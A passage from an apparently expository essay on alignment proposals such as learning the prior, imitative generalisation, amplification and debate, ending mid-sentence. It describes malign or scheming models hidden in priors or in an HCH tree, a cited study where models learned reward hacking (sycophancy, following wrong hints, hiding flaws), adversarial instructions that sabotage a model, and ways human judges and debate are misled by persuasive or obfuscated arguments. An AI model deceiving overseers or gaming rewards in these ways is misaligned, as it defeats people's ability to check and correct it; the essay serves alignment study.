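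Kosoy sketched a method that does better when each question has two possible answers and every model gives a definite one. She assumes that the correct model has a prior probability of at least δ and that all the malign models together have at most ε. The system drops every model below δ and adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining models that support each answer. It gives an answer if that answer's total leads by more than ε, or if no remaining model supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks the person and drops the models that were wrong. Malign models can't create a lead larger than ε by themselves, so the harmless models must also favor, on balance, any answer that leads by that much.

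The number of questions is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each reply removes about half of the remaining probability. Once that probability falls to about ε, at most about ε/δ models can remain, and each reply removes at least one. If ε is 1/100 and δ is 1/10,000, the two stages take about 7 and 100 questions, which a hospital could manage.

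However, if the correct model takes 100 bits more to specify than an effective malign one, ε/δ is at least 2^100, or about 10^30. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of a ratio this large or larger. He noted that 100 bits would be a tiny difference for models a trillion bits long. Cohen guessed that the correct model would be shorter, because a malign model has to work out both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a much longer one and run it.

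Even a small ratio would help only if the system could compare several models. Christiano expected efficient methods to run a single model most of the time, so running enough models to compare might multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training a group of networks from different random starting points. Hubinger saw strong evidence that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly. If so, they might all make the same error, and without any disagreement among them the system would never query the human.

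Developers who wanted to rely on a copying model for high-stakes forecasts would therefore have to show that malign models don't vastly outweigh the correct one under the network's prior. They would also need a practical training method that keeps a faithful model among those it compares. Choosing a human prior meets neither requirement, because both depend on the learner that copies it.

Copying human forecasts also requires people who can learn what they need from D. If D contains billions of examples, nobody can read them all, and a network trained directly on D may forecast better than people who have seen only a fraction of it. Christiano next proposed having the computer search for a text that sums up the lessons of D, which people could use to make their forecasts.

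## Assumptions fitted to data and judged by a human

Even if the hospital had a billion records, people could read a few pages about what the records show. Christiano calls this background text Z. It might describe some forecasting models, list a few assumptions and estimate quantities such as how fast an infection spreads. People would take everything in Z as given and use it to forecast next winter's admissions.

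A computer searches for the text, and human judgement guides the search. People judge how plausible Z is before they see the records, which gives Prior(Z). They also take Z on faith and say how probable it makes an answer y to a question x, which gives P(y|x, Z). Engineers train a model f to predict these conditional forecasts, so that the computer can test Z on every record without asking anyone. It looks for the Z with the highest value of

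log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y|x, Z) over all records (x, y) in D.

A text loses points if people find it implausible, and it loses more whenever it leads them to give a low probability to what actually happened. Z* is the text with the highest score. Each person only has to think about one record at a time.

Beth Barnes (2021), who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. In her example, people have to label photographs of dogs without knowing the names of the breeds. In the labelled photographs, D, every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones, D*, some stand on grass. A neural network may learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule fits D as well as the rule that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves, but people find the second rule far more plausible.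 If they think it 1,000 times as likely, it has an advantage of about ten bits, which the photographs in D don't reduce.

People first rate a range of texts and use each one to label photographs. Engineers fit one model to the ratings and another to the labels, then start the search. As the search reaches new texts, they collect more judgements about them and retrain both models. Finally, people use Z* to label a random sample of the new photographs, and engineers train a third model to copy those labels. The third model can still fail in rare cases, as can any model that copies human forecasts.

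If the records are independent of one another given Z, the score is, apart from a constant, the log of the probability that a person would give Z after reading all of D and updating correctly. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed exposition of the proposal, therefore treats the method as a search for the single most probable text, while acknowledging that Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty. For example, Z could be the statement that each patient infects between 2 and 3 other people on average, with every value in that range equally likely. The prior term measures how far Z narrows people's initial beliefs. If they began with every value from 0 to 16 equally likely, the prior term would lower this range's score by 4 bits. It would lower the score of a range from 2.50 to 2.51 by about 10.6 bits, so the narrower range would have to fit the records about 6.6 bits better to match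 the wider one's score.

### A margin of 40 bits

Suppose the computer is comparing two texts on 1,000 records. One text is ordinary. People give it a prior probability of 2^(−20), and their forecasts lose 0.50 bits per record when they rely on it. The other text claims that simulators control events and that forecasters should predict whatever suits the simulators. People give it a prior probability of 2^(−60).

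| Text | Cost under the prior | Loss on 1,000 records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 bits | 500 bits | 520 bits |
| Simulators, same fit | 60 bits | 500 bits | 560 bits |
| Simulators, 0.05 bits better per record | 60 bits | 450 bits | 510 bits |

If the two texts fit equally well, the simulator text stays 40 bits behind no matter how many records there are. If it fits 0.05 bits better per record, it catches up after 40/0.05 = 800 records, and after 1,000 it leads by ten bits. With a billion records, it would need an advantage of only 0.00000004 bits per record to catch up.

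Human scepticism therefore gives the ordinary text a head start, whereas with the camera feed nobody knew whether the malign hypotheses started ahead or behind. The head start is finite, so better predictions can overcome it, and people who are wrong about simulators can still learn that they are.

The simulator text can gain on the ordinary one only by improving the forecasts of people who rely on it. For example, it might include the detail that admissions fall on certain dates because the simulators are saving computing power. But another text could give the dates without mentioning simulators. If stating them adds t bits to the ordinary text's prior penalty, and the new text also loses 0.45 bits per record, its total is 470 + t. This beats the simulator text's 510 whenever t is less than 40. So the simulator text can win a complete search only if people think the pattern of dates has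 a probability below 2^(−40) on ordinary assumptions. That would resemble Kosoy's example of the physical constant that only simulators explain, and people might then have good reason to believe in simulators.

A real search is incomplete, though, and may find the simulator text without finding the plainer one. Once the simulator text is selected as Z*, people's doubts about it no longer affect the result, because they have to take Z* as given when they forecast D*. Even someone who finds simulators absurd has to predict what the simulators would do.

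Some of Z may only matter for the new questions. For example, a sentence about next winter's vaccine doesn't affect forecasts of past admissions, so only the prior can count against it. If people give the sentence a one-in-eight chance of being true, including it adds a three-bit penalty without improving the fit, so the search should leave it out. A false sentence can still remain in Z if it is part of a story that improves the fit to the data, or if people are almost sure it is true, which makes the penalty very small.

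### The human as a programming language

Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Learning the prior*, was unsure what separated f from Z once engineers optimised them together. The model f would normally have far more parameters than Z, so it might store facts about the data and predict well regardless of what Z contained. Christiano answered that storing these facts would not improve f's score, because f is trained to match people's forecasts given Z, not the real outcomes. If Z doesn't mention a winter peak in admissions and people relying on it consider a peak unlikely, f has to give the peak a low probability too. The peak can improve the score only if the search puts it into Z.

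Steiner then asked whether starting with a human-like f was like choosing the programming language of a universal prior. Christiano replied that the language was the assisted human, Z was the program (more exactly, a description of a distribution over programs), and f was an efficient approximation to a calculation that nobody could do in full.

An indirect model could gain weight through a text that tells people to trust whatever a certain procedure predicts. Such a text would play the role that the interpreter played in Christiano's clumsy language. The universal prior penalizes such a program only for its length. Here, people also judge whether the procedure deserves their trust, and they must be able to carry it out. Nobody can simulate a universe with pencil and paper, so an unaided human could not use many of the programs that make the universal prior dangerous. Assistants that answer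 questions for people would relax this limit.

A prior based on human judgement also need not favour a text just because it is short. A longer text usually makes more claims and so has more ways to be wrong, but a long table of plausible measurements may be more credible than a short sentence about simulators.

### Texts that score well for the wrong reasons

All of this depends on f and the model of the prior accurately matching people's judgements. Because the search looks for high scores, it may find a text that the models rate highly but people would reject. Barnes therefore has engineers collect new judgements as the search proceeds, which should catch such texts. Christiano adds that f only has to be accurate for texts close to the current Z.

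Human judgment won't catch a text that also fools people. Suppose a persuasive introduction makes people rate the simulator text at 2^(−30) without adding any evidence. The text's disadvantage shrinks from 40 bits to 10, and with a gain of 0.05 bits per record it catches up after 200 records instead of 800. The search doesn't need a motive to find such an introduction, because anything that raises people's rating of the text also raises its score.

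One of Barnes's readers asked how the method differs from training an oracle to explain its predictions and penalising explanations that sound fishy. Another commenter replied that the oracle's explanation need not match its actual reasoning, so a convincing explanation is little evidence of how it will answer new questions. With imitative generalisation, people have to make their forecasts from the text Z, so a text that is eloquent but doesn't help them predict the records scores poorly. However, a text that helps with past records can still be misleading about new questions.

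Steiner also worried that Z might contain patterns that teach a trainable f things no ordinary reader would get from the text. He considered having a second model reject anything that didn't look like human writing. He thought this would sharply limit the hidden information but not eliminate it, because a filter strict enough to stop it all would also prevent Z from being superhuman. Christiano answered that Z is only there to help people make forecasts, so nothing in the search would favor a secret code that nobody can use. But this does not rule out wording that influences people without their noticing.

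Language models are open to this kind of influence. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method, also called GEPA, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve its results. In one test, the researchers reversed the goal and searched for additions to the instructions, such as trivia, that would make the model do badly. The additions couldn't contradict the task or remove any information needed to solve it. The researchers developed one such instruction on the 2022 to 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, then tried it on GPT-5 Mini with the 30 problems from 2025. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, although the instruction still described the task and the required form of the answer.

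We can't tell from this experiment how easily wording could mislead people. But f is also a network, so a search could find text that f scores wrongly, even if the same text wouldn't mislead people. New human judgements would reveal the difference only if engineers collected them for that text before relying on f's score.

### Asking people for very small probabilities

The 40-bit margin depends on people being able to meaningfully assign a text a probability of 2^(−60), but nobody has an intuition for numbers that small. Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask for them, and proposes asking people which of two texts is more plausible, then fitting a model to their answers. Christiano also thought people might find it easier to report a ratio between two priors than a probability.

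Comparisons show which text people prefer, but they measure large gaps poorly. A common way to turn choices into scores is to take the log odds that people choose one text over the other. If they choose the ordinary text 999 times out of 1,000, it scores about ten bits higher. If it scored 40 bits higher, engineers would have to collect about a trillion choices, on average, to see one go the other way. They could instead compare a chain of texts, each a few bits less plausible than the one before, but the errors would add up.

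The scale matters because the computer adds the prior to the fit. If the engineers' method halves all prior differences, the margin falls to 20 bits, and the simulator text with the better fit catches up after 400 records. So the engineers could rank every pair of texts correctly and still choose the wrong Z*.

Random errors are also a problem, because the search tends to select texts that people overrate. Suppose the search covers a million texts, and people's log prior for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten bits. The most overrated text would typically gain nearly 50 bits, more than the whole margin. This figure is only a rough guide, because errors on similar texts are unlikely to be independent. Averaging more judgements would reduce only the errors that differ between judges.

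Human priors are also inconsistent. People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which can't be right because the story is true only if the part is. They might therefore give a vivid account of why admissions rise in winter a higher score after someone adds an unnecessary claim to it. While studying the optimisation problem, Christiano was willing to treat the human as a source of reasonable priors and leave such errors for later. He expected methods that extend human judgement to deal with many of them.

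### Judging a thousand statements together

Even a careful person may be unable to judge a long text as a whole. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger studied this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), and *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains their argument. Irving supposes that Z is too large to read and that people consult it through a model that makes statements about the task. Prior(Z) is then most naturally the probability that every statement the model can make is true.

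This probability depends heavily on how the statements are related. Suppose there are 1,000 statements and people are 99 per cent sure of each. If the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99^1,000, which is about 1 in 23,000, or 14.5 bits. If they are either all true or all false, the probability is 99 per cent, or 0.0145 bits. With a million statements, the figure could be anything from 0.0145 to 14,500 bits, although people would give the same answer about each statement in either case. A margin of 40 bits is meaningless when the uncertainty is thousands of bits. If the statements contradicted each other, the probability would be zero.

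Irving's example suggests that the statements can't be divided cleanly into independent groups. Many language models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, and the points between two sentences correspond to sentences of their own. One can start with a description of a husky and change it a little at a time until it becomes a remark about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no obvious place to divide the sequence. Earlier experiments found smooth changes of this kind, along with occasional jumps from a sentence to its opposite. Such a jump would make Z contradict itself unless the model also gave a probability for each statement.

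Irving also considered whether people could work out the probability of the whole text from judgements about a few statements at a time. The exposition uses a four-sided die to show that this does not always work. The statements "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" each have a probability of 1/2, and each pair is true together with a probability of 1/4, but the three cannot all be true at once. Replacing the last statement with "1 or 4" leaves the single and pairwise probabilities unchanged, but all three statements are now true when the die shows 1, which has a probability of 1/4.

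Someone who checks only pairs therefore cannot tell an impossible text from one with a probability of 1/4. The same problem arises with larger groups. A false account of the world could look reasonable wherever anyone examined it, if finding its contradictions required considering more statements together than people can manage. A search could produce such an account without being designed to, because a text is not penalized for contradictions that people miss.

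A commenter on Barnes's post suggested that people could avoid the difficulty by judging whether a change improves Z, without needing an exact probability. But changing one statement can affect how likely many others are to be true together, so the judgement may still depend on the whole text. Irving and Shah concluded that researchers need to understand when estimates from small groups fail, so that they know how large a safety margin to leave. Researchers would also need to prevent people from trusting such estimates where they don't apply. In a later comment on the *Notes*, Irving saw two ways to make the system safe. The simplified probabilities might be accurate enough for the remaining error to fit within the safety margin, or developers might restrict the system to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

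### How large Z has to be

A short Z would avoid many of these problems, but it might not forecast well enough. Christiano saw from the start that the approach might not be competitive, because searching for Z and learning f together might be much harder than fitting a network directly to D. The forecasts might also be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D, since such a person learns things that don't fit into a few pages of assumptions.

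Dog breeds are a mild case of this. Barnes points out that people recognise them better from examples than from written descriptions, and that a diagram might help. She then imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from text alone. This person would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel, which would make Z extremely long. Barnes is even less sure how words could teach someone what a network has learned about protein folding.

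Her alternative is to let Z contain a neural network, with notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might label neuron 327 as detecting dogs' ears and the final neuron as identifying huskies. The blind person could then run the network and reason from the ears, tails and fluffy coats it detects, without following every calculation. The computer would adjust the weights and the notes together. It could start from a network already trained on D, which would make the search easier.

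But the notes have to be true. A part of the network that detects snow would fit D just as well if it were labelled "husky" in the notes. Barnes hopes that people would reject this note when they saw that the part responded to snow and ignored ears, tails and fur. Under this version, Prior(Z) depends on whether the network's structure supports the notes. She says it is unclear what kind of notes could let people understand a complex network well enough to judge it.

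Christiano moved in the same direction. In 2020 he imagined that Z could be much larger than a neural network, with another model producing parts of it on request. About a year later, he told a reader, jon_crescent, that he had largely moved away from this idea. A network trained on D is a condensed form of what can be learned from D, so a competitive Z only has to hold as much as the network does. He expected Z to be about the same size as the network's weights and to resemble them closely. He doubted this would be easy and wondered whether it merely restated the original problem. For the time being, he was considering a human with enough time to study all of Z in detail.

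According to the *Notes*, Irving also thought that Z would probably be weights, or at least something that shares their structure. Imitative generalisation would then come close to "microscope AI", a proposal associated with Chris Olah. In it, developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use this knowledge without ever running the network to make decisions. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as searching directly for the understandable object that such a study would produce.

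If Z consists of weights, human judgement may have much less influence over which Z is chosen, because people have no opinion about whether a particular weight should be 0.31 or 0.32. If they find all settings about equally plausible, the prior term barely distinguishes between networks, and the choice depends on fit and on where the search began. If the search began with a network trained on D, its starting point reflects the neural network's own prior, which Christiano wanted to replace. A reasoner hidden in those weights could be selected because it predicts well. The human prior would count against it only if the notes revealed it, or if people could see that the notes were false.

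Christiano returned to this kind of problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. The model may contain information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the footage looks normal. One strategy in the report uses imitative generalisation to find a change to people's Bayes net, which represents the world as linked variables. A computer would learn how people, helped by AI assistants, would make predictions after each possible change, and look for the change that led to the best predictions.

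If the best change includes a variable that people recognise as tampering, they can now ask about it. But another change might predict the footage equally well with variables that mean nothing to them. People would then have to prefer the understandable version because it seems more plausible. As with the huskies, a human prior helps most when several options fit the data equally well, provided that people can understand them.

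### Tests with readable instructions

Barnes called imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm. In a 2021 podcast interview that the *Notes* quote, she said the direction seemed right, but she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. Nobody appears to have tested the whole method at scale since then. In 2026, a commenter on a related experiment still considered the method promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

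In that experiment, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026) studied whether a system can store what it learns in readable text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* compares GEPA, which changes a language model's written instructions, with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights. The three tasks had deliberately flawed scoring rules. In the first, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the model earned points for agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically. In the second, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned points for following it. In the third, the model earned points for playing down flaws in word puzzles it had made.

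When GEPA's instructions led the model to use a trick often, they usually stated the trick. In the case of the trusting users, the instructions were to confirm a suspicion if the user acted on advice without checking it, and to debunk the suspicion if the user consulted professionals. Models trained by reinforcement learning used such tricks at similar rates but mentioned them less reliably in their reasoning. When the researchers had a language model remove the objectionable instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real goal improved.

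This supports the hope that learning through text makes bad strategies easier to find. But the test differs from imitative generalisation in two important ways. The search did not use human judgements of plausibility, and the researchers removed bad instructions only afterwards. The language model that read the text also had its own tendencies and was not trained to copy what people would conclude from it.

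The difference in readers matters for Steiner's question about f. Biddulph and colleagues warn that if a model already cheats without instructions, GEPA doesn't have to write the trick down. In an early version of the puzzle task, the model often left out criticism of its work before the search had started. The researchers had to demand criticism more forcefully before GEPA had to teach the model to leave it out. In Christiano's terms, this information was already in the reader, so it did not have to appear in Z. An f that copied people perfectly would avoid this problem, but an f built from a language model might have that model's habits.

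Some text also made the model more likely to cheat without describing how. After the researchers removed the main description of cheating, instructions to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model support users' delusions. Telling it that it was a logic engine working with a grading script made it copy a planted answer more often. Cheating was still less common than with the full instructions, and the researchers thought a careful person could probably spot such remnants. Spotting them would be harder in a text of a million pages.

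The evidence on competitiveness is mixed. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper about a software assistant, GEPA's developers report gains of up to 20 percentage points over GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. But in two of the three tasks Biddulph and colleagues studied, no written instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model already trained on the task closed part of the gap. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, though the researchers saw many ways to improve the method.

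These instructions were short enough for one person to read, and the model they guided had already learned a lot in its original training. Christiano's method would have to put into Z whatever people need to learn from a billion records, so Z might be far too long for anyone to read. In that case, he planned to have AI assistants find the relevant parts and help people judge them.

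## Human judgement extended by amplification and debate

Suppose people forecast hospital admissions from a few good pages of background text, but a neural network trained directly on D has 0.1 bits less loss per record. Over a billion records, the network's total loss is 100 million bits lower. The hospital then has a strong reason to use the network, even though Christiano wanted to avoid relying on the network's prior.

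The same problem could recur in the search for Z. If people can carry out a learning procedure that takes ten million bits to write down and forecasts as well as the network, a text telling them to follow it ends up about 90 million bits ahead of the ordinary text. A penalty of 40 or even 40,000 bits for implausibility is too small to change this. An unaided human prior therefore fails Christiano's test of competitiveness once there is enough data, and a reasoner with a better prior can take over.

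To go beyond human level, Christiano wants people to have a richer Z, judge its plausibility better and draw better forecasts from it. Z could be a whole library of facts and rules of thumb. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. Someone who did this would answer much better than they could from memory, but would still be using their own judgement. Nobody could read the whole library, so Christiano relies on two methods that let people use it anyway.

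### Assistants and opponents

The first method is amplification. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a person, H, who can break a question into sub-questions. A separate copy of H answers each one in the same kind of workspace and can ask further sub-questions. When the first H has learned enough, she answers the original question. If the copies take real time, the whole tree has to finish within her time limit, but pausing her clock while they work gives her extra time to think.

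No hospital could hire a tree of people for every forecast. Engineers would instead train a model to predict what H would answer with help, use copies of that model as H's assistants, and repeat this with the more capable team. The process is meant to approximate an ideal called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a tree in which every person can consult further copies of H.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the second method. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Debate can also save the judge a lot of reading. If an argument splits into ten parts at each of six levels, it has a million parts at the bottom, but the debaters can reach the one they dispute in six steps.

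### A library that nobody writes out

Christiano considered texts trillions of words long, which no computer could adjust word by word. He proposed a second model, Mz, that produces any part of such a text, Z, on request. Mz could return the word at a given position, but he doubted that this would work and preferred a tree that Mz unpacks one step at a time. The object at the top is simple enough for Mz to relate it to slightly simpler ones, and so on down to pieces that a person can read. With ten branches at each node, twelve levels are enough for a trillion pieces, and a reader who follows one branch sees only twelve nodes.

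Christiano has the computer search over z, a short list of numbers that determines which library Mz unpacks. People, with the help of amplification, show Mz what sensible libraries look like, and the computer then looks for the z with the best combined score for plausibility and fit.

Take the question of whether the hospital will admit more than 200 patients in the second week of January. A forecaster reads the library's top page, which traces admissions to the spread of infection and the new vaccine, and splits the question into parts. One assistant follows the branch on infection and reports that the library implies 240 admissions without a vaccine. Others find that half the people at risk will have had the vaccine, and that it prevents 40 per cent of admissions among those who take it. The forecaster calculates

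240 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 192

and, after allowing for the uncertainty that the library describes, puts the chance of more than 200 admissions at 40 per cent. In practice, a model trained to imitate this whole team would give the answer.

Meanwhile, two debaters argue about whether the library is plausible to someone who has not seen the records. One attacks the figure of 40 per cent and cites a page elsewhere in the library that conflicts with it. The other cites a page on how such vaccines work. The judge reads both pages, and verdicts like this one determine Prior(z). These verdicts matter a great deal here, because only the prior can count against a false claim about the new vaccine. They are also harder to get right than the forecast because, as the *Notes* point out, a forecaster may need only a small part of Z, whereas the prior probability of Z depends on all of it.

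jon_crescent objected that the assistants are themselves machine-learning models. If they learn to help with old questions and then help with new ones, the forecasts again depend on how a network generalises. Christiano answered that engineers should train the assistants on both sets of questions. He also thought that people would not come across unfamiliar parts of the library when they turned to the new questions. The model that evaluates Prior(z) gains by finding any passage that makes the library needlessly complex, so training should already have reached every passage that a later forecast could use.

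Christiano was excited about the proposal when he published it, because he thought it might overcome one of the largest remaining obstacles to amplification and debate. But he also thought it very possible that the proposal would fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

### Optimisation among the people consulted

Every step in the January forecast is something a person might do, but the tree as a whole may still pursue something its members don't want. Even in a tree of well-meaning people, a piece of advice can spread because its wording leads people to pass it on. If each person who receives it includes it in three sub-questions, it reaches 3^10, or about 59,000, people after ten levels. The tree will tend to contain more of whatever wording spreads best, whether or not the advice is true.

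Christiano's 2019 post "Universality and consequentialism within HCH" examines this danger. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the worry is that selection among ideas passed between 10^100 people should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans. Evolution had no goals but produced agents that have them, and an enormous tree might likewise develop a pattern of questions and answers that pursues an aim no participant has. The malign hypothesis would then run on human judgement instead of the physics of a simple universe.

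Nobody has shown that such a pattern would arise, and a realistic tree would be far smaller. Defenders of imitation can also argue that if a careful group of people would go wrong this way, so would human research on the same problem. But the members of the tree are less varied than those of a research community. They are all copies of one person, so they share that person's blind spots, and they can't get to know each other over years of work.

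Competitiveness also matters inside the tree. jon_crescent asked why people couldn't give the assistants D itself, without first condensing it into a library. Christiano replied that the assistants would still have to decide what to do with D, and would have to use it at least as well as ordinary machine learning does. He added that HCH needs to be competitive to stay stable "against internal optimization pressure". If the tree's official way of reasoning is worse than some alternative, members who look for whatever works will find the alternative and start to rely on it. That alternative may have aims of its own, as in the first argument for better priors.

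Christiano's 2019 post proposed a filter. After the tree answers a question, the filter searches the record of the tree's work for the best argument that something in it is wrong. It then checks whether people should reject the answer in light of that argument. The people who do the checking have their own tree, which withholds any answer that fails the same kind of check.

The filter repeats its check three times and goes by the majority. Suppose a computation has a probability ε of turning malicious, and a check requires k times as much work and so has a probability of about kε. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two checks fail is about

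3(kε)² = 3k²ε².

If ε is one in a million and k is ten, this is about one in three billion. The filter is much more reliable than the computation it checks whenever 3k²ε is well below one, as it is here.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a question that tends to corrupt anyone who works on it may corrupt all three checks. Shah calls this the harder case and says he did not understand the proposed answer well. He believes the hope is that only a small part of the computation can be malicious, and that a group too small to contain the same malicious pattern can detect it.

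### Knowing everything that the hidden reasoner knows

The filter can only work if the people checking the tree understand whatever is happening inside it. Christiano tried to define this requirement in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Let E be our own expectations, E₁ those of the tree, and E₂ the beliefs we could reasonably attribute to some computation, such as a schemer hidden in the tree. The tree "epistemically dominates" the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

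E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In other words, whatever we learn about what the tree and the hidden reasoner believe, we adopt the tree's beliefs. If the tree expects 192 admissions and the hidden reasoner expects 260, we expect 192. A tree is universal if it dominates every computation up to a complexity that grows with the tree's size.

A universal tree could protect a prior in two ways. First, it would recognise malicious models, because it would have all the information they have about their own goals. Second, it could supply the prior over models. By universality, this prior would be better than the one a malicious model uses, so the malicious model would predict worse than the tree and have little influence. The second protection relies on Christiano's competitiveness argument, with an amplified human in place of an ideal one.

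But the definition depends on who is judging. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. An amplified prior is therefore still a particular person's prior. The definition also doesn't require the tree's beliefs to be true. Shah observes that a tree could satisfy the definition by producing arguments that convince us for bad reasons. One remedy is to show each person only short, simple messages that are unlikely to mislead them, but Christiano points out that this also excludes whatever people know only in richer contexts.

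Christiano was most concerned about methods that work without anyone being able to explain why. His example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain consistency rules, the program chooses the one that maximises a particular mathematical quantity, then reads its forecast from one entry. If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain information about the world too, and a universal tree has to be able to use that information. He did not expect every good method to have a clean argument in its favour, so the tree would have to rely on some methods because of their track record and work out afterwards what their numbers mean.

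He was fairly hopeful that a careful Bayesian could do this. If one interpretation of the table explains both why the program obeys its rules and why it predicts well, it may deserve a higher prior than two separate explanations. But a malign hypothesis would also have a good record until it deviates. When people accept a method for its record alone, their prior no longer protects them through their understanding of its content, only through their judgement about which successful methods to trust. The tree needs such methods to compete, and each one it accepts leaves less of the result to direct human judgement.

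### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate was meant to help people judge claims they could not work out alone. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the method with human judges and debaters. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but also found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought they might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

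In arithmetic, for example, a quick test can prove that a very large number has a divisor other than 1 and itself without finding it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. He splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range, but not which one. The judge can check only one division, so the honest debater must pick a range to split again. If only one range contains a divisor each time, his chance of picking correctly is one in ten in the first round and one in a million over six rounds. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the divisor is either, so questioning him won't reveal it.

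The honest debater could make a sound argument based on the quick test, and the dishonest debater would fail to find a flaw in it. But the judge would then have two long arguments for opposite conclusions, with no flaw found in either.

Writing the arguments out in full does not solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a human can check may be vastly longer than one an AI can check. If its length grew as the cube of the AI version's length, a 10,000-step argument would become a trillion steps long. Debaters can therefore explore only a small part of the long version, and the flaw may be outside that part.

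The effect on Prior(Z) could be severe. Suppose people would ordinarily give a text about simulators a probability of 2^(−60), and a debater defends it with an argument of 1,000 steps. The judge finds each step 99.9 per cent likely and treats the steps as independent. The conclusion then appears to have a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, which reduces the penalty from 60 bits to 1.4. Judges could protect themselves by ignoring every long argument, but they would then also reject the true and surprising ideas that the library needs to match a neural network. The search would also favour libraries whose flaws are hardest to find.

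Prover-estimator debate, which theorists proposed in 2025, takes away some of the dishonest debater's advantage. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give each part a probability, and the prover must then pick an estimate and show that it is wrong. In the divisor example, the estimator can spread its doubt over all ten ranges. The dishonest prover can't show that any one range deserves more confidence, because he doesn't know where the divisor is. Obfuscation no longer helps a false claim win, but it can still stop an honest prover from establishing a true one. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Researchers who discussed the result disagreed about how much it should reduce concern over methods that split questions into parts.

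A library of thousands of connected statements seems a poor fit for this condition, because small changes to each statement can change the library's total probability by many bits. A judge who is usually right is also not enough for a search over libraries. Each verdict from a judge who is right 99 times out of 100 supplies at most log(99), or about 6.6 bits, of evidence. A margin of 40 bits would require at least seven independent verdicts, but a well-hidden flaw would mislead the judge in the same way each time, so the verdicts would not be independent.

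For the same reason, an experiment showing that debate helps people beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin would only weakly support an amplified prior. Some researchers now want to test with human participants whether debate very reliably leads to the right answer. Others expect language models to transfer what they learn on checkable questions to less precise ones. In that case, debate would be valuable if it made this transfer more reliable without using too many resources.

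### Feedback on the reasoning

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020), which he relates to *Learning the prior*, starts from the fact that people can correct much more than answers. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He regards norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, so a system shouldn't necessarily treat them as the maximisation of some set of values. A review by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy distinguishes learning normativity from learning people's values and from imitating people. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, begins with the problem that nobody has a perfect measure of success for a system to optimise.

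One of Demski's requirements is process-level feedback, which lets people correct how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. A doctor could accept the forecast of 192 admissions but object if the system had reached it by working out what simulators want. Unlike feedback on answers alone, this could count against a malign hypothesis before it gave its first false answer. Demski wants people to be able to correct the whole system this way, including the part that interprets their feedback.

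This would make a human prior more than a starting set of probabilities, since people could keep rejecting kinds of reasoning they had not anticipated. But they would need to see the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Evan Hubinger raised a related difficulty in a comment on universality that Shah summarises. During training, a search for ways to deceive people could leave its results in a network's weights. The finished network would no longer perform the search, so someone who inspected it for deceptive reasoning might find none. An overseer would therefore have to understand the whole training process.

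The doctor can object to a sentence about simulators because she understands it. If the forecast came from a million small judgements, or from a table of numbers that works for no known reason, she would need assistants to tell her what the reasoning was and whether it was acceptable. Other people would then need more assistants to help them judge the first assistants' reasoning. As an amplified prior goes further beyond what people could work out for themselves, whether it counts as human depends more on the method that combines their judgements and less on anything that one of them has understood and endorsed.

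## Models trained on human writing

Language models already give developers a way to learn probabilities from people with less work than having them judge thousands of statements. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. Since it gives a probability to any text, it might stand in for a human prior. But it learns what people write, which can differ a great deal from what they believe.

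### What gets written down

In the January example, forecasters put the chance of more than 200 admissions at 40 per cent. Suppose local newspapers report nine out of ten such weeks, but only one in 15 of the quieter ones. Among the weeks that make it into an article, the share with more than 200 admissions is

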